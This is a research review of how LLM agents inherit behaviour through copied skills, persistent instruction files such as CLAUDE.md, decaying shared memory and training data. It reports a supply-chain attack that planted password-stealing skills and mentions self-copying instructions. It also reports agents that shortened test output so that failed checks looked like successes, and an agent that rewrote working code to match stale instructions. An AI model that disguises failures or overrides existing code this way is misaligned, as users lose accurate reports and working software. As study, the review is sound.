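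Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survived in small groups because some groups happened to consist entirely of collective users and did very well. Their own test gives this explanation little support. They had each user play 16 games per generation instead of four, which should average out such luck, but the results barely changed. Free-riding is also less tempting in small groups, because a contributor gets more back and one player's refusal makes up more of what the others respond to.

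The label "selfish" can also be misleading. In small groups sharing a resource, welfare reached 91% even though 44% of users were selfish. Most of the selfish users used Gemini, whose selfish strategies harvested little enough to preserve the resource.

Selecting successful agents doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), 12 agents started with ten units each and played a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The prompt that asked the new agents to write a strategy included the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations.

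Under the same survival rule, donations tended to rise over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fall among GPT-4o agents, with no clear trend for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the most successful Claude run, generous agents were increasingly likely to survive in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that the same selection rule can favour opposite behaviour depending on how the other agents respond.

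A donor in Vallinder and Hughes's game could see how the recipient had recently treated others, so generous agents could benefit from their reputation. Players in Willis and colleagues' games saw only how many others had cooperated. This difference may explain why cooperation could spread in the first experiment but collapsed in large groups in the second, though the two studies also used different models, games and methods of copying. Vallinder and Hughes did not vary group size, so it remains unclear whether reputation would prevent the collapse among 64 players.

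## Agent skills copied between repositories

Developers who copy agent skills, such as instructions for reviewing a design or deploying a website, seldom have scores to compare, whereas users in Willis and colleagues' games could compare their earnings before copying anyone. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025. By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories.

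Developers share skills by copying folders from one repository to another, because skills have no central registry or package manager. Developers get most shared code libraries through a package manager, which downloads a named version and can later update it.

### How an agent loads a skill

Each skill folder contains a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions. It may also contain scripts and reference documents. An agent loads these in stages, as Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*. The agent first reads only the name and description of each installed skill. If it judges that a task matches a description, it loads that skill's instructions. It opens or runs the other files only when the instructions call for them.

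A skill therefore affects code only if someone copies it into a repository and an agent then loads it for a task. A skill with a vague description could reach thousands of repositories and do nothing in most of them, and repository histories would record only the copying. Developers seem to know that the description matters. In 1,126 adapted copies that Wu and colleagues examined, the most common type of edit was to the skill's metadata, and 85% of those edits changed the description.

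Skills change what agents do. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 80 tasks in which rules that maintainers had added to real skills applied. Agents with the newer version of a skill took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often than agents with the older version. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the skill, the gain was about half as large on average.

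### Who does the copying

Developers can find skills in registries, or in catalogues, which are repositories that collect skills from many authors. One registry, skills.sh, lists skills that developers have added with the command `npx skills add`.

A repository's history shows when a skill was added and which account committed it, but seldom who chose it. The same commit can result whether a developer told an agent to install a particular skill or asked for help with deployment and let the agent find a suitable one. Destefanis and colleagues did not determine how many skills agents create or maintain. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or bot on 37.6% of commits that revised skills, about the same as the 40.5% for other commits in the same repositories. But their figure for skills covers revisions, not first copies, and a signature doesn't show whose idea the change was.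 The studies below therefore measure which skills repositories acquire, and can't separate people's preferences from agents' preferences.

### Exact copies and near copies

In the GitSkills collection, 50.5% of files are byte-for-byte copies of another file. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for looser resemblances among 137,470 skills from another registry, comparing metadata, prose and code separately. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill, and 95.3% of the matching pairs were by different authors. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but with the ten largest accounts excluded, 56.1% of skills still closely resembled another.

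*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched skills in ordinary projects to skills on skills.sh by both name and text. This is better evidence of copying than similar text alone, because different people can write similar instructions for the same job. Of 2,462 matched skills for software engineering, 1,841 (75%) had entered the project almost word for word, with a similarity above 0.99.

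This seems to conflict with another result from Zhu, Guo and colleagues, who found that 97% of pairs within families of same-named skills were modified variants. Part of the difference comes from how strictly a match is defined, because changing one character makes a skill a modified variant but leaves its similarity to the original above 0.99. Counting pairs also makes exact copying look rarer. If a skill has nine copies, five exact and four each edited differently, 56% of the copies are exact, but only 15 of the 45 pairs among the original and its copies (33%) are identical. But Gao and colleagues' method misses skills that adopters renamed or rewrote heavily, so 75% is probably somewhat too high.

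### Working out where a copy came from

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) uses the dated histories of the files in GitSkills to reconstruct who copied skills from whom, which a count of copies at one moment can't show. The reconstruction covers 2,193,119 adoptions, where an adoption is a repository acquiring a skill. The collection contains 1,612,846 distinct skills, so at least 64% of them never reached a second repository in exactly the same form.

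Seddik infers sources from commits that add ten or more skills at once. It treats an earlier repository as the source if that repository already held at least half of the added skills that existed elsewhere. Each skill that the source held first counts as a transmission. Skills added fewer than ten at a time count as individual adoptions with no known source.

Suppose a developer installs twelve skills in one commit, four from each of three authors, and a catalogue had collected all twelve a week earlier. No author has half of the skills, but the catalogue has all of them, so under Seddik's rule the catalogue counts as the source, even though the developer never opened it.

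In 1,534 folders, an installation tool had recorded when it copied the skill and from where. Seddik's date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had the skill before the folder did in 99.1%. But Seddik's rule for inferring the source identified the recorded one in only 26.7%, usually because it picked a catalogue instead. The dates are therefore reliable, but the inferred sources are better evidence of which repositories distribute skills than of who wrote them or where each developer found them.

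### Catalogues, popularity and stars

Repositories copied whole catalogues, or bundles of skills from them, far more often than they adopted single skills, so the 2.19 million adoptions reflect far fewer separate decisions. A skill can spread because of the collection it is in, even if nobody who copied the collection wanted that skill. Geneticists call this hitchhiking when a gene becomes common because it sits beside a favoured one. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found a similar concentration in a collection of 138,133 unique skills, where a single repository held 17,284 of them while 47% of repositories held exactly one.

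Seddik modelled which earlier repository a bundle comes from, using each candidate's number of skills, past copies, stars and age. The coefficient on the logarithm of past copies was 1.64. If the logarithm is natural, a repository with twice as many past copies is about three times (2^1.64) as likely to be chosen, other things being equal. The coefficient plays the same role as the exponent α in the formula for conformist copying, where values above 1 exaggerate an existing lead, so by this measure the choice of repository is conformist. The choice of individual skill is not, because a skill with twice as many adopters attracted less than twice as many new ones.

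This pattern doesn't establish that developers look at how often others have copied a catalogue, because a catalogue that is easy to find, or that an installation guide recommends, would also collect copies early and keep collecting them. Seddik's rule may also strengthen the pattern, since it can credit a large catalogue with skills that developers took from elsewhere. The model accounts for the number of skills a repository holds, but not for how visible the repository is.

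A repository's star count is a very poor guide to how many skills others copy from it, although stars, which GitHub users give to repositories they like or want to remember, are the most obvious public sign of prestige. Seddik ranked repositories using data from before April 2026 and checked which ones passed on skills afterwards. Ranking them by past copies found 4.0 times as many later transmissions as ranking them by stars. Most of the leading sources without stars were ordinary projects rather than catalogues.

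The data are evidence against a simple prestige bias towards the most starred repositories. Developers may still copy from people or companies they respect, since a well-known name can matter more than a star count. Testing this would require showing developers or agents the same skill under different names.

### The reproduction number and its spread

The reproduction number is the average number of new copies made from each existing copy. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. If the number stays above one, the number of copies tends to grow, and if it stays below one, the copying dies out.

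The average doesn't show how unevenly cases contribute to transmission. Epidemiologists measure this with a dispersion parameter, k, where a smaller value means that fewer cases cause most of the transmission. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* that k was around 0.1 early in the pandemic and that about 10% of infected people caused 80% of later infections. Seddik's estimate of k for agent skills is 0.086.

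*Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* sets out the usual model behind k, in which each case has its own expected number of onward transmissions and luck determines the actual number. If R is the reproduction number, the chance that an adoption passes the skill to nobody is:

P(none) = (1 + R/k)⁻ᵏ

With R = 1 and k = 0.086, 80% of adoptions would lead to no further copies. The average can still be one because a few adoptions lead to copies in many repositories. About 8% of adoptions would account for 80% of the copies.

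The same model gives the chance, q, that a line of copies starting from one adoption eventually dies out. For that to happen, the line started by every onward copy has to die out too, which gives:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)⁻ᵏ

At R = 2, the solution below 1 is about 0.90, so about nine in ten lines would end even though each adoption leads to two more on average. The table compares this with more even transmission.

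| Dispersion | Passes to nobody, R = 1 | Passes to nobody, R = 2 | Line dies out, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.086 (skills) | 80% | 76% | 90% |
| k = 1 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Very large k (differences due only to luck) | 37% | 14% | 20% |

The values of R here are assumptions. Simply counting copies in Seddik's records can't give the true value, because each adoption has at most one source, so the average number of recorded onward copies per adoption is always below one. This holds even when copying is growing fast, because the newest adoptions have had no time to be copied.

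The estimate of k may also exaggerate the unevenness. Skills copied one at a time have no recorded source, so the data undercount transmissions from the repositories they came from and wrongly attribute some transmissions to catalogues. The formula treats each adoption as independent, but a developer who copies a catalogue adopts hundreds of skills at once.

Even so, when transmission is this uneven, one skill's success is weak evidence that it has any advantage. In the example, a line still has a 90% chance of disappearing after its reproduction number doubles from one to two, and a mediocre skill in the right catalogue could outlast it.

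Review should be more efficient because a few repositories matter far more than the rest. Seddik estimated that removing high-risk skills from the 100 repositories that the model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later high-risk adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most starred. This assumes that developers wouldn't have found the same skills elsewhere, though some probably would have. Even removing them from repositories ranked with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of these adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills.

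### What adopters edit

Gao and colleagues found that 53% of the registry-matched skills stayed unchanged after a project adopted them. They also compared 188 skills that adopters had altered when they adopted them with 256 skills that had no known registry source and that maintainers had changed over time.

| Type of edit | On adopting a registry skill | While maintaining a local skill |
|---|---|---|
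| Layout and formatting | 49% | 20% |
| Bundled files | 28% | 21% |
| Steps of the workflow | 20% | 38% |
| Licence, authorship and similar details | 18% | 6% |
| Firm rules and prohibitions | 16% | 28% |
| Conversion for another platform | 12% | 0% |

Adopters mostly adapted the skills to their own projects. In one case, they replaced the library recommended in an Android skill with the one their project used. They removed material almost as often as they added it, whereas maintainers of local skills made about six additions for every removal. Adopters also often deleted licences and claims of authorship, which would make it harder for the next person to choose what to copy based on the author's reputation.

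Edits to copied skills rarely changed the instructions for dealing with the user (1.6% of altered skills) or handling failures (5.9%). A mistake in those instructions is likely to be copied along with the skill unless someone corrects it at the source first.

### Why corrections seldom reach the copies

Correcting the source does little for existing copies. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies incorporated a later edit to their source, and cites a study in which copied code files received security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to skills, because most edits to a skill are less urgent than a security fix.

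Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Of the 1,295 copies that projects never changed, 40% lacked at least one update made to the registry version. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original had changed, and 62% of those copies had diverged from the original instead of incorporating the update.

Seddik followed groups of repositories that held the same version of a skill. Only 11.1% of changes to the skill reached every repository in a group, though changes were much more likely to reach them all if a single owner controlled every copy. Outdated Stack Overflow snippets persisted in much the same way.

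Updates also may not fix much. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 commits that developers had made to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15% of the commits and more after 12.5%. The other reported fewer after 11% and more after 7%. Most commits made no difference to either scanner, though some may have fixed problems that the scanners don't check for.

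### Whether riskier skills spread further

Seddik flagged skills that include executable files, approve tool use in advance or instruct agents to do risky things. A flagged skill is not necessarily malicious, since many useful skills need to run commands. Flagged skills reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with an expected 41.1% if the flags were distributed among skills at random.

This is evidence against a general advantage for risky skills, but it may not mean that developers avoid them. If flagged skills tend to occur in the same repositories, they will reach fewer repositories in total even if each spreads as widely as any other skill. Skills with scripts may also be tied to one project and of little use elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found that 87% of the most frequently revised skills were packages with extra documents, scripts or project-specific files.

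Seddik also found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. Both results can be true because the first compares different skills, while the second compares versions of the same skill. Suppose 1,000 skills without commands have three copies each and 200 skills with commands have two each. Skills with commands make up 17% of all skills but only 12% of the 3,400 copies. If 30 copies then gain commands and 10 lose them, the number of copies with commands rises from 400 to 420. That is still about 12% of all copies, so skills with commands remain underrepresented even though more copies gained commands than lost them.

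The gain came from adopters replacing their copy with another version of the skill. Biased transformation, in which each adopter tends to add commands, seems not to explain it, because in Seddik's data adopters' own edits added and removed capabilities about equally often. Later versions may contain more commands, so developers who switch to a newer version for some other reason would also get the extra commands. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of skills mentioned more shell commands in their last version than in their first, while 4% mentioned fewer.

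Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of adapted copies contained added text that matched a security-sensitive pattern, most often a reference to passwords or other sensitive files. They treat a match as a reason for review, not as a confirmed risk. Seddik compared copies with the exact version each came from and found that most of these added lines had replaced similar ones, so the 18.6% figure overstates how much risk adopters introduced.

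Skills that resemble a malicious skill do not always contain its malicious instructions. In January 2026, attackers placed more than 1,200 malicious skills in the collection for OpenClaw, an agent platform. Zhu, Guo and colleagues identified 22 distinct skills that installed the attackers' password-stealing program, then searched for other skills that resembled them. The similar skills mostly shared the legitimate part without the malicious command, and only three of the links between similar skills retained the command. The attackers seem to have added their command to instructions that were already circulating.

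## Instructions that persist in project files and shared notes

Unlike a skill, an instruction file reaches the agent in every session, whatever the task. Claude Code inserts the project's CLAUDE.md directly after the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the tool's maker. When Claude Code has to condense a long session, it rereads the main file from disk and inserts it again, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An instruction can therefore keep influencing new code without further copying, as long as it stays in the file. It can stay there even if it isn't useful, because agents generally obey it and people seldom delete it.

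### Which instructions recur

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The share was 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. The median project had 818 words of instructions.

About half of the projects with such files had a rule about verifying work before calling it finished, and nearly as many had one about writing tests. Rules about security are much rarer. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, classified 332 files by hand and found testing instructions in 75.9% but security instructions in only 14.8%. Most agents therefore seem to work without the kind of security reminder that improved new code in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

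Some rules contradict one another across projects. Of the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI, while about half as many require it. Anyone who counts agents' work by looking for signatures will miss work that follows the prohibitions.

Most of the recurring rules don't seem to have spread as text. Only 3.4% of projects' instructions shared a paragraph word for word with those of at least two other owners, and in about half of these cases the text also showed signs of a tool that writes or extends instruction files. Projects with similar needs can arrive at the same rule separately, which would be attraction rather than copying. Models that draft the files can do the same, and 17.7% of the instructions first appeared in a commit with an AI's signature. But Zarzycki's test misses reworded copies, so it can't rule out that some of these rules spread from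 project to project.

### Why old instructions accumulate

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled on average. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words and removed fewer than 15.

Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite soon began growing again, faster than before.

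The chance that someone deletes a single instruction falls as the instruction gets older. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added it, and deleting it might bring back the problem it solved. In its simplest form, the model is:

chance of deletion at age a = h₀ · e^(−ba)

Chakrabarti estimates that an instruction's chance of being individually deleted halves every 3.1 commits (a forgetting rate of 0.222 per commit), and calculates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted this way. A starting chance of about 6% per commit gives roughly that result. If the chance stayed at 6%, only about 5% of instructions would remain after 50 commits. The forecast leaves out mass rewrites, which would still remove many of the surviving instructions.

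Deletions would also become rarer with age if bad instructions were deleted early and good ones were kept. Chakrabarti tested this explanation, and it fitted the data worse than a constant chance of deletion did. The histories alone can't show that forgetting is the cause, so Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which a model maintained a list of instructions for another model over 51 rounds. The maintainer never saw the requirements, only reports of failures. Without notes, the lists ended with 211% more instructions than a reference list. When the maintainer could record why it had added each instruction, the excess was 1.4%. The other model met 44% of the requirements either way. In a shorter test, notes from unrelated tasks also kept the lists short, but the other model then met fewer requirements, so the content of the notes matters.

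Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions gave no reason. Often only one person knows why an instruction is there. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the main author of an AGENTS.md file did 96% of its upkeep on average. Chakrabarti found that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, so an instruction may be less likely to be deleted after its author leaves.

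Estimates of how often people edit these files differ widely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that companies never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them, whereas 81.8% of the projects in Zarzycki's census had edited their instructions. The company figure covers more kinds of file, and the census includes only popular projects with recent activity. Even frequently edited files may keep old lines, since most edits add text.

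### How many instructions are wrong or redundant

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched projects' instruction files for references to code that had existed when the project added the file but had since disappeared. They flagged at least one such reference in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but flagged references made up only 1.27% of the 18,048 they checked. Of the 50 flagged references they inspected by hand, 32 were genuine. Their method also misses references added in later edits.

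References to files and folders are mostly accurate too. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, estimated that 2.2% of 41,090 such references were wrong, compared with 3.5% in README files, which projects write for people. When moving code broke a reference, developers fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit.

Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate. The existing code broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian suggest that many of these rules describe the structure a team wants rather than the one it has.

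A correct instruction can also be redundant. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found that the files of 62 out of 100 popular projects repeated rules that formatting or checking tools already enforce. Such an instruction can stay in the file indefinitely because the code complies with it whether or not the agent pays attention to it.

### Whether instruction files help agents

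Agents follow many instructions that don't help them finish the task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The average success rate was 2.4% higher with the developers' files than with no file, and 2% lower with model-written files than with no file. Either difference could easily be due to chance. On 300 more tasks from well-known projects, model-written files again made no significant difference.

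The instruction files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests and read more files. Model-written instruction files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23% on average, and developer-written ones raised it by up to 19%. Most instruction files include an overview of the repository, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

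Other studies are more favourable. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues on 124 pull requests, in which an agent finished faster and wrote less text when it had an AGENTS.md file. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things, since a file can shorten an agent's output while adding to what it must read. But Gloaguen's agents also took more steps, so the results do conflict. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite work by Shepard and Albrecht, who improved instruction files by testing them on artificial bugs and found that agents then solved more tasks. A typical file may be much less useful than a tested one.

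A task's tests may also miss the benefit of AI configuration files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that, among open-source projects that adopted coding agents as their first AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% in those without the files and by 27% in those with them. They warn that careful teams may be more likely to write such files, which could explain some of the gap.

### Stale instructions in real projects

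Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Another listed the steps for adding a component, and the third gave the location of some code. After the lines became outdated, maintainers edited the files containing them between 2 and 13 times without correcting the lines. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

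| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the tasks required the code in the third line, and agents ignored it. A stale instruction can therefore be present in every session but have no effect until a task needs it. Removing the second line didn't fully work, because agents in 20 runs guessed the old folder from the structure of the code, even though no copy of the wrong path remained.

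Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the success rate did not reveal a problem. The old test command ran no tests, but the agents had shortened its output so that the failure looked like a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this instruction, the first check of the fix tested nothing. Sonnet also needed about two more tool calls than with the corrected command, though this estimate is tentative. In the 133 runs where agents used an outdated path, they mentioned the problem to the user 21 times and never suggested correcting the instruction. Agents were not asked to edit the instruction files, and none did in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would meet the same obstacle.

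Outdated instructions about how to write code can do more damage, because nothing stops an agent from carrying them out. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which an old specification led an agent to connect combat damage to a part of the program that the developer had replaced. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents mostly followed the instruction file over the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

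### The one-sentence fix and its cost

Xu and Wu's remedy, the sentence that gives existing code precedence over documentation, also directs agents to list every mismatch in their final reply. It is in the user's own instruction file, so it applies to all of that user's projects. With the sentence added, the rewrites stopped and every run passed its tests. Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in all 160 of these runs, which gives someone a chance to correct the documentation.

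The fix depends on the code being right and the file being out of date, as was true in all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects. When a team writes a rule to change existing code, the fix would lead agents to keep writing the old pattern. Many of the broken rules that Ghimire and Damian found seem to be of this kind. The fix could also weaken a new security rule that the existing code doesn't yet follow. Marking which rules are meant to change existing code might avoid this, but Xu and Wu didn't test files that contained both kinds of rule.

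### A store in which text decays

Text in a repository stays until someone deletes it, so its survival is weak evidence that agents find it useful. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) instead gave agents a shared store in which text disappeared unless they rewrote it.

Three agents used the store for 100 cycles, beginning each with no memory of earlier ones. The prompt contained instructions to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work, but no particular task. The agents could send one another messages and could list, read, write or add to named entries in the store. Each agent could write at most 5,000 characters per cycle.

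After each cycle, software replaced some of the letters and digits in stored text and messages. The probability of corruption followed an S-shaped curve centred on an age of ten cycles:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

Here a is the number of cycles since an agent wrote the text. The probability is about 3% at three cycles, 50% at ten, and over 95% at sixteen, when the software deleted the text. An agent could save a passage by writing it out again, which reset its age to zero. Adding to an entry didn't protect the older parts. Entry names stayed readable until the software deleted the whole entry.

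Jones and Hauert ran the experiment ten times, five times with one agent each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and five times with two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent. The agents invented worlds, characters and stories, and they developed different ways of keeping them:

- In four runs, they kept adding to a few large entries, so 38% to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupt.
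- In four others, they wrote new entries labelled by cycle and read them in the next one, which kept corruption to between 5% and 18%.
- In the remaining two, they used the names of entries as a kind of memory, creating 824 names in one run and 1,690 in the other, and often never read the entries themselves.

The store usually held 100 or more entries, but the agents together read only about eight different ones per cycle, so which entries lasted depended heavily on which ones they reopened. Names of people and places survived best, some for almost the whole run. Invented words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles.

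### How Jones and Hauert measured persistence

The first measure counted distinctive terms that agents wrote at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. No text could last 20 cycles without being rewritten, so these terms had outlasted their original copies. A model might invent the same name repeatedly without having read it, so Jones and Hauert separated terms that appeared in several runs from those that appeared in only one. A term that persists throughout one run and appears in no other is good evidence of copying. The method isn't perfect, since its list of unique terms includes ordinary words such as "User" and "Earth".

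For the second measure, Jones and Hauert looked for longer patterns. They cut each run's text into 1,000-character pieces and used a model to represent each piece's meaning as a list of numbers. They then looked for sequences of pieces that resembled earlier sequences, and compared the result with 100 randomly shuffled versions of the same text. All ten runs had more structured repetition than the shuffled versions at distances of more than 15 cycles.

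This is weaker evidence of inheritance. If the prompt tended to make agents write a summary, a scene and a reflection in that order every cycle, the sequence would recur throughout the run, and shuffling would destroy it, even if no agent had read the earlier text. Runs in which agents couldn't read the store would show how much repetition arises this way. Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they ran no version without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the agents' behaviour.

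The experiment separates two kinds of persistence that look the same in a repository. A name in the decaying store lasted only because agents kept reproducing it, whereas a line in AGENTS.md can last because nobody changes or deletes it. Neither kind of persistence shows that the text was useful, and the experiment included no task that the text could have helped with.

### When an instruction would spread

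To persist in the decaying store, a piece of text needed at least one successor before the software deleted it. To spread, it would need more than one on average. The same condition applies to an instruction that asks agents to copy it. Its reproduction number, the measure used earlier for skills, has to be above one:

R = n × c

Here n is the average number of sessions that load a copy before someone removes it, and c is the average number of new copies that each session produces. A new copy counts only if it reaches a place that agents will load from and that didn't already contain the instruction.

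If a copy of an instruction lasts for 1,000 sessions, the instruction spreads when those sessions produce more than one new copy on average. If someone removes each copy after 50 sessions, it spreads only when those 50 sessions produce more than one. Instructions that are harder to delete can therefore spread with less frequent copying. As with skills, many lines of copies would still die out by chance, and growth would slow as fewer projects remained without the instruction.

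Ordinary instructions seem to be far below the threshold. They last a long time, but agents have little reason to copy them elsewhere. Zarzycki singles out one widely shared set of guidelines, but it appeared in the instructions of only 32 of 5,998 projects, and people may have put it there themselves. However, researchers have demonstrated self-copying instructions among agents. Reviewing every change to an instruction file would keep out some new copies, and pruning the file regularly would leave less time for existing ones to be copied again.

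## Published code returning to models through training

Model weights are the slower of the two channels through which agents inherit code. A line deleted from an instruction file stops reaching new agents within minutes, but a habit in a model's weights stays until someone trains a new version. New versions learn partly from public code, and models write a growing share of that code, so one model's habits could reach its successors. For this to happen, models must write code differently from people, their output must change the overall body of public code, and later models must learn from that change.

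### Naming styles in public code

Naming habits are among the easiest coding habits to measure. For example, a programmer can write a two-word name in snake case (`max_length`) or camel case (`maxLength`). In *code-transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked naming choices in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to papers on the preprint server arXiv, from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. In Python, snake case rose from 40.7% of function names in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also grew longer, while single-letter variables and names ending in digits became rarer. The trends were weaker in C and C++.

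Models share these preferences. In one comparison of programming-contest solutions, most models used more snake case and longer names than people who submitted theirs before 2020. But contest programmers work in a hurry on code that nobody will maintain, so almost any careful programmer would differ from them in the same ways.

Nearly all the models wrote less complex C and C++ solutions than people did, with fewer branches and loops, but every model's Python solutions were more complex. GitHub code showed no clear trend in complexity, but after early 2023 it scored better on maintainability and "estimated bugs", as model-written code does. The formula for estimated bugs counts the symbols and names in a program, so the estimate can fall without the code containing fewer mistakes.

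Xu and colleagues also scored how similar the models' solutions were to people's, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Python solutions that models wrote from the problem alone scored 0.21 to 0.27. When the models also received a person's solution to revise, the scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. Models therefore add much more of their own style to public code when they write from scratch, as in a new project, than when they edit existing code.

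### Less variety among new projects

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) measured whether real projects are becoming more alike, which that experiment did not do. It described the names in each repository with 27 numbers, such as average length and the share in snake case, then calculated the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, the distance fell by 19.7% between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The other five languages also ended with declines, though these began at different times and some followed years of growing variety.

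The researchers also compared repositories created in September 2025 that had a commit message mentioning one of five AI tools or models with those that did not. The table shows how often function names in each group used the language's most common style.

| Language | Prevalent style | AI mentioned | AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
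| JavaScript | camel case | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| TypeScript | camel case | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Go | camel case | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Java | camel case | 85.6% | 77.8% |

Projects that mentioned AI used the majority style more in all six languages. If models caused this, they are exaggerating each language's existing convention instead of spreading one style everywhere. The true gaps may be larger, because many projects in the last column probably used AI without saying so. But a commit message can mention Claude just because the software connects to Claude, even if Claude wrote none of it.

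Local differences have survived. In five of the six languages, even among the newest projects, repositories were more alike when their owners had worked together or shared collaborators than when their owners were less closely connected. Copying may explain this, but people with similar habits may also choose to work together.

### Why the trend does not identify its cause

Models learned snake case from people, so a rise in snake case looks the same whether models are spreading it or people are continuing a trend already present in the training data. Xu and colleagues found that some of the trends had begun before language models were widely used. A popular style checker or a change in who publishes code could also have caused the rise.

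By a rough calculation, if people's habits had not changed since early 2023, models would have had to name 15% of functions by late 2025 to raise the average share of snake case names from 40.7% to 49.8%, even if they used snake case every time. If they used it 80% of the time, they would have had to name 23%. For comparison, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* traced 11.1% of merged lines to AI in early 2026, in a different set of repositories. Models could therefore account for the whole rise only if much of their work left no trace, which is possible because code pasted from a chat window carries no signature.

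Tamura and Tsugawa grouped repositories by creation date but analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it. Older projects had therefore had more time to change, which further weakens the comparison. They make no causal claim and did not test whether projects are converging on the style of those that mention AI.

### Languages and libraries that models choose

The choice of language or library matters more than names because later code depends on it. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models benchmark tasks that did not specify a language, and the models used Python for 90% to 97% of them. When asked to start projects for which Python was a poor fit, the models still used it 58% of the time, more than any other language. In 83% of these project tasks, they contradicted their own language recommendations. They also favoured well-established libraries,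 which makes it harder for newer ones to gain users.

A popular language gains from this only if models choose it more often than its share of the code they learned from, as in conformist copying. Choosing Python more than 90% of the time meets that condition, since Python makes up far less than 90% of public code. But developers usually choose the language before a model starts work, and in an established project they have already chosen most of the libraries too. The models' defaults can take full effect only in new projects, where they determine what later agents find.

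The evidence that such choices change later training data is indirect. Agents write a substantial share of new public code, and public code has shifted toward the patterns they use. *Model See, Model Do?* found that a model's training data affects which bugs it reproduces. Each finding supports a separate step of the loop, but none of the studies followed a library from one model's output into another model's training set and then into that model's choices. Model developers also filter and reweight their training data, so a library could double its share of GitHub without doubling its share of the training data.

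### Recursive training and the loss of rare forms

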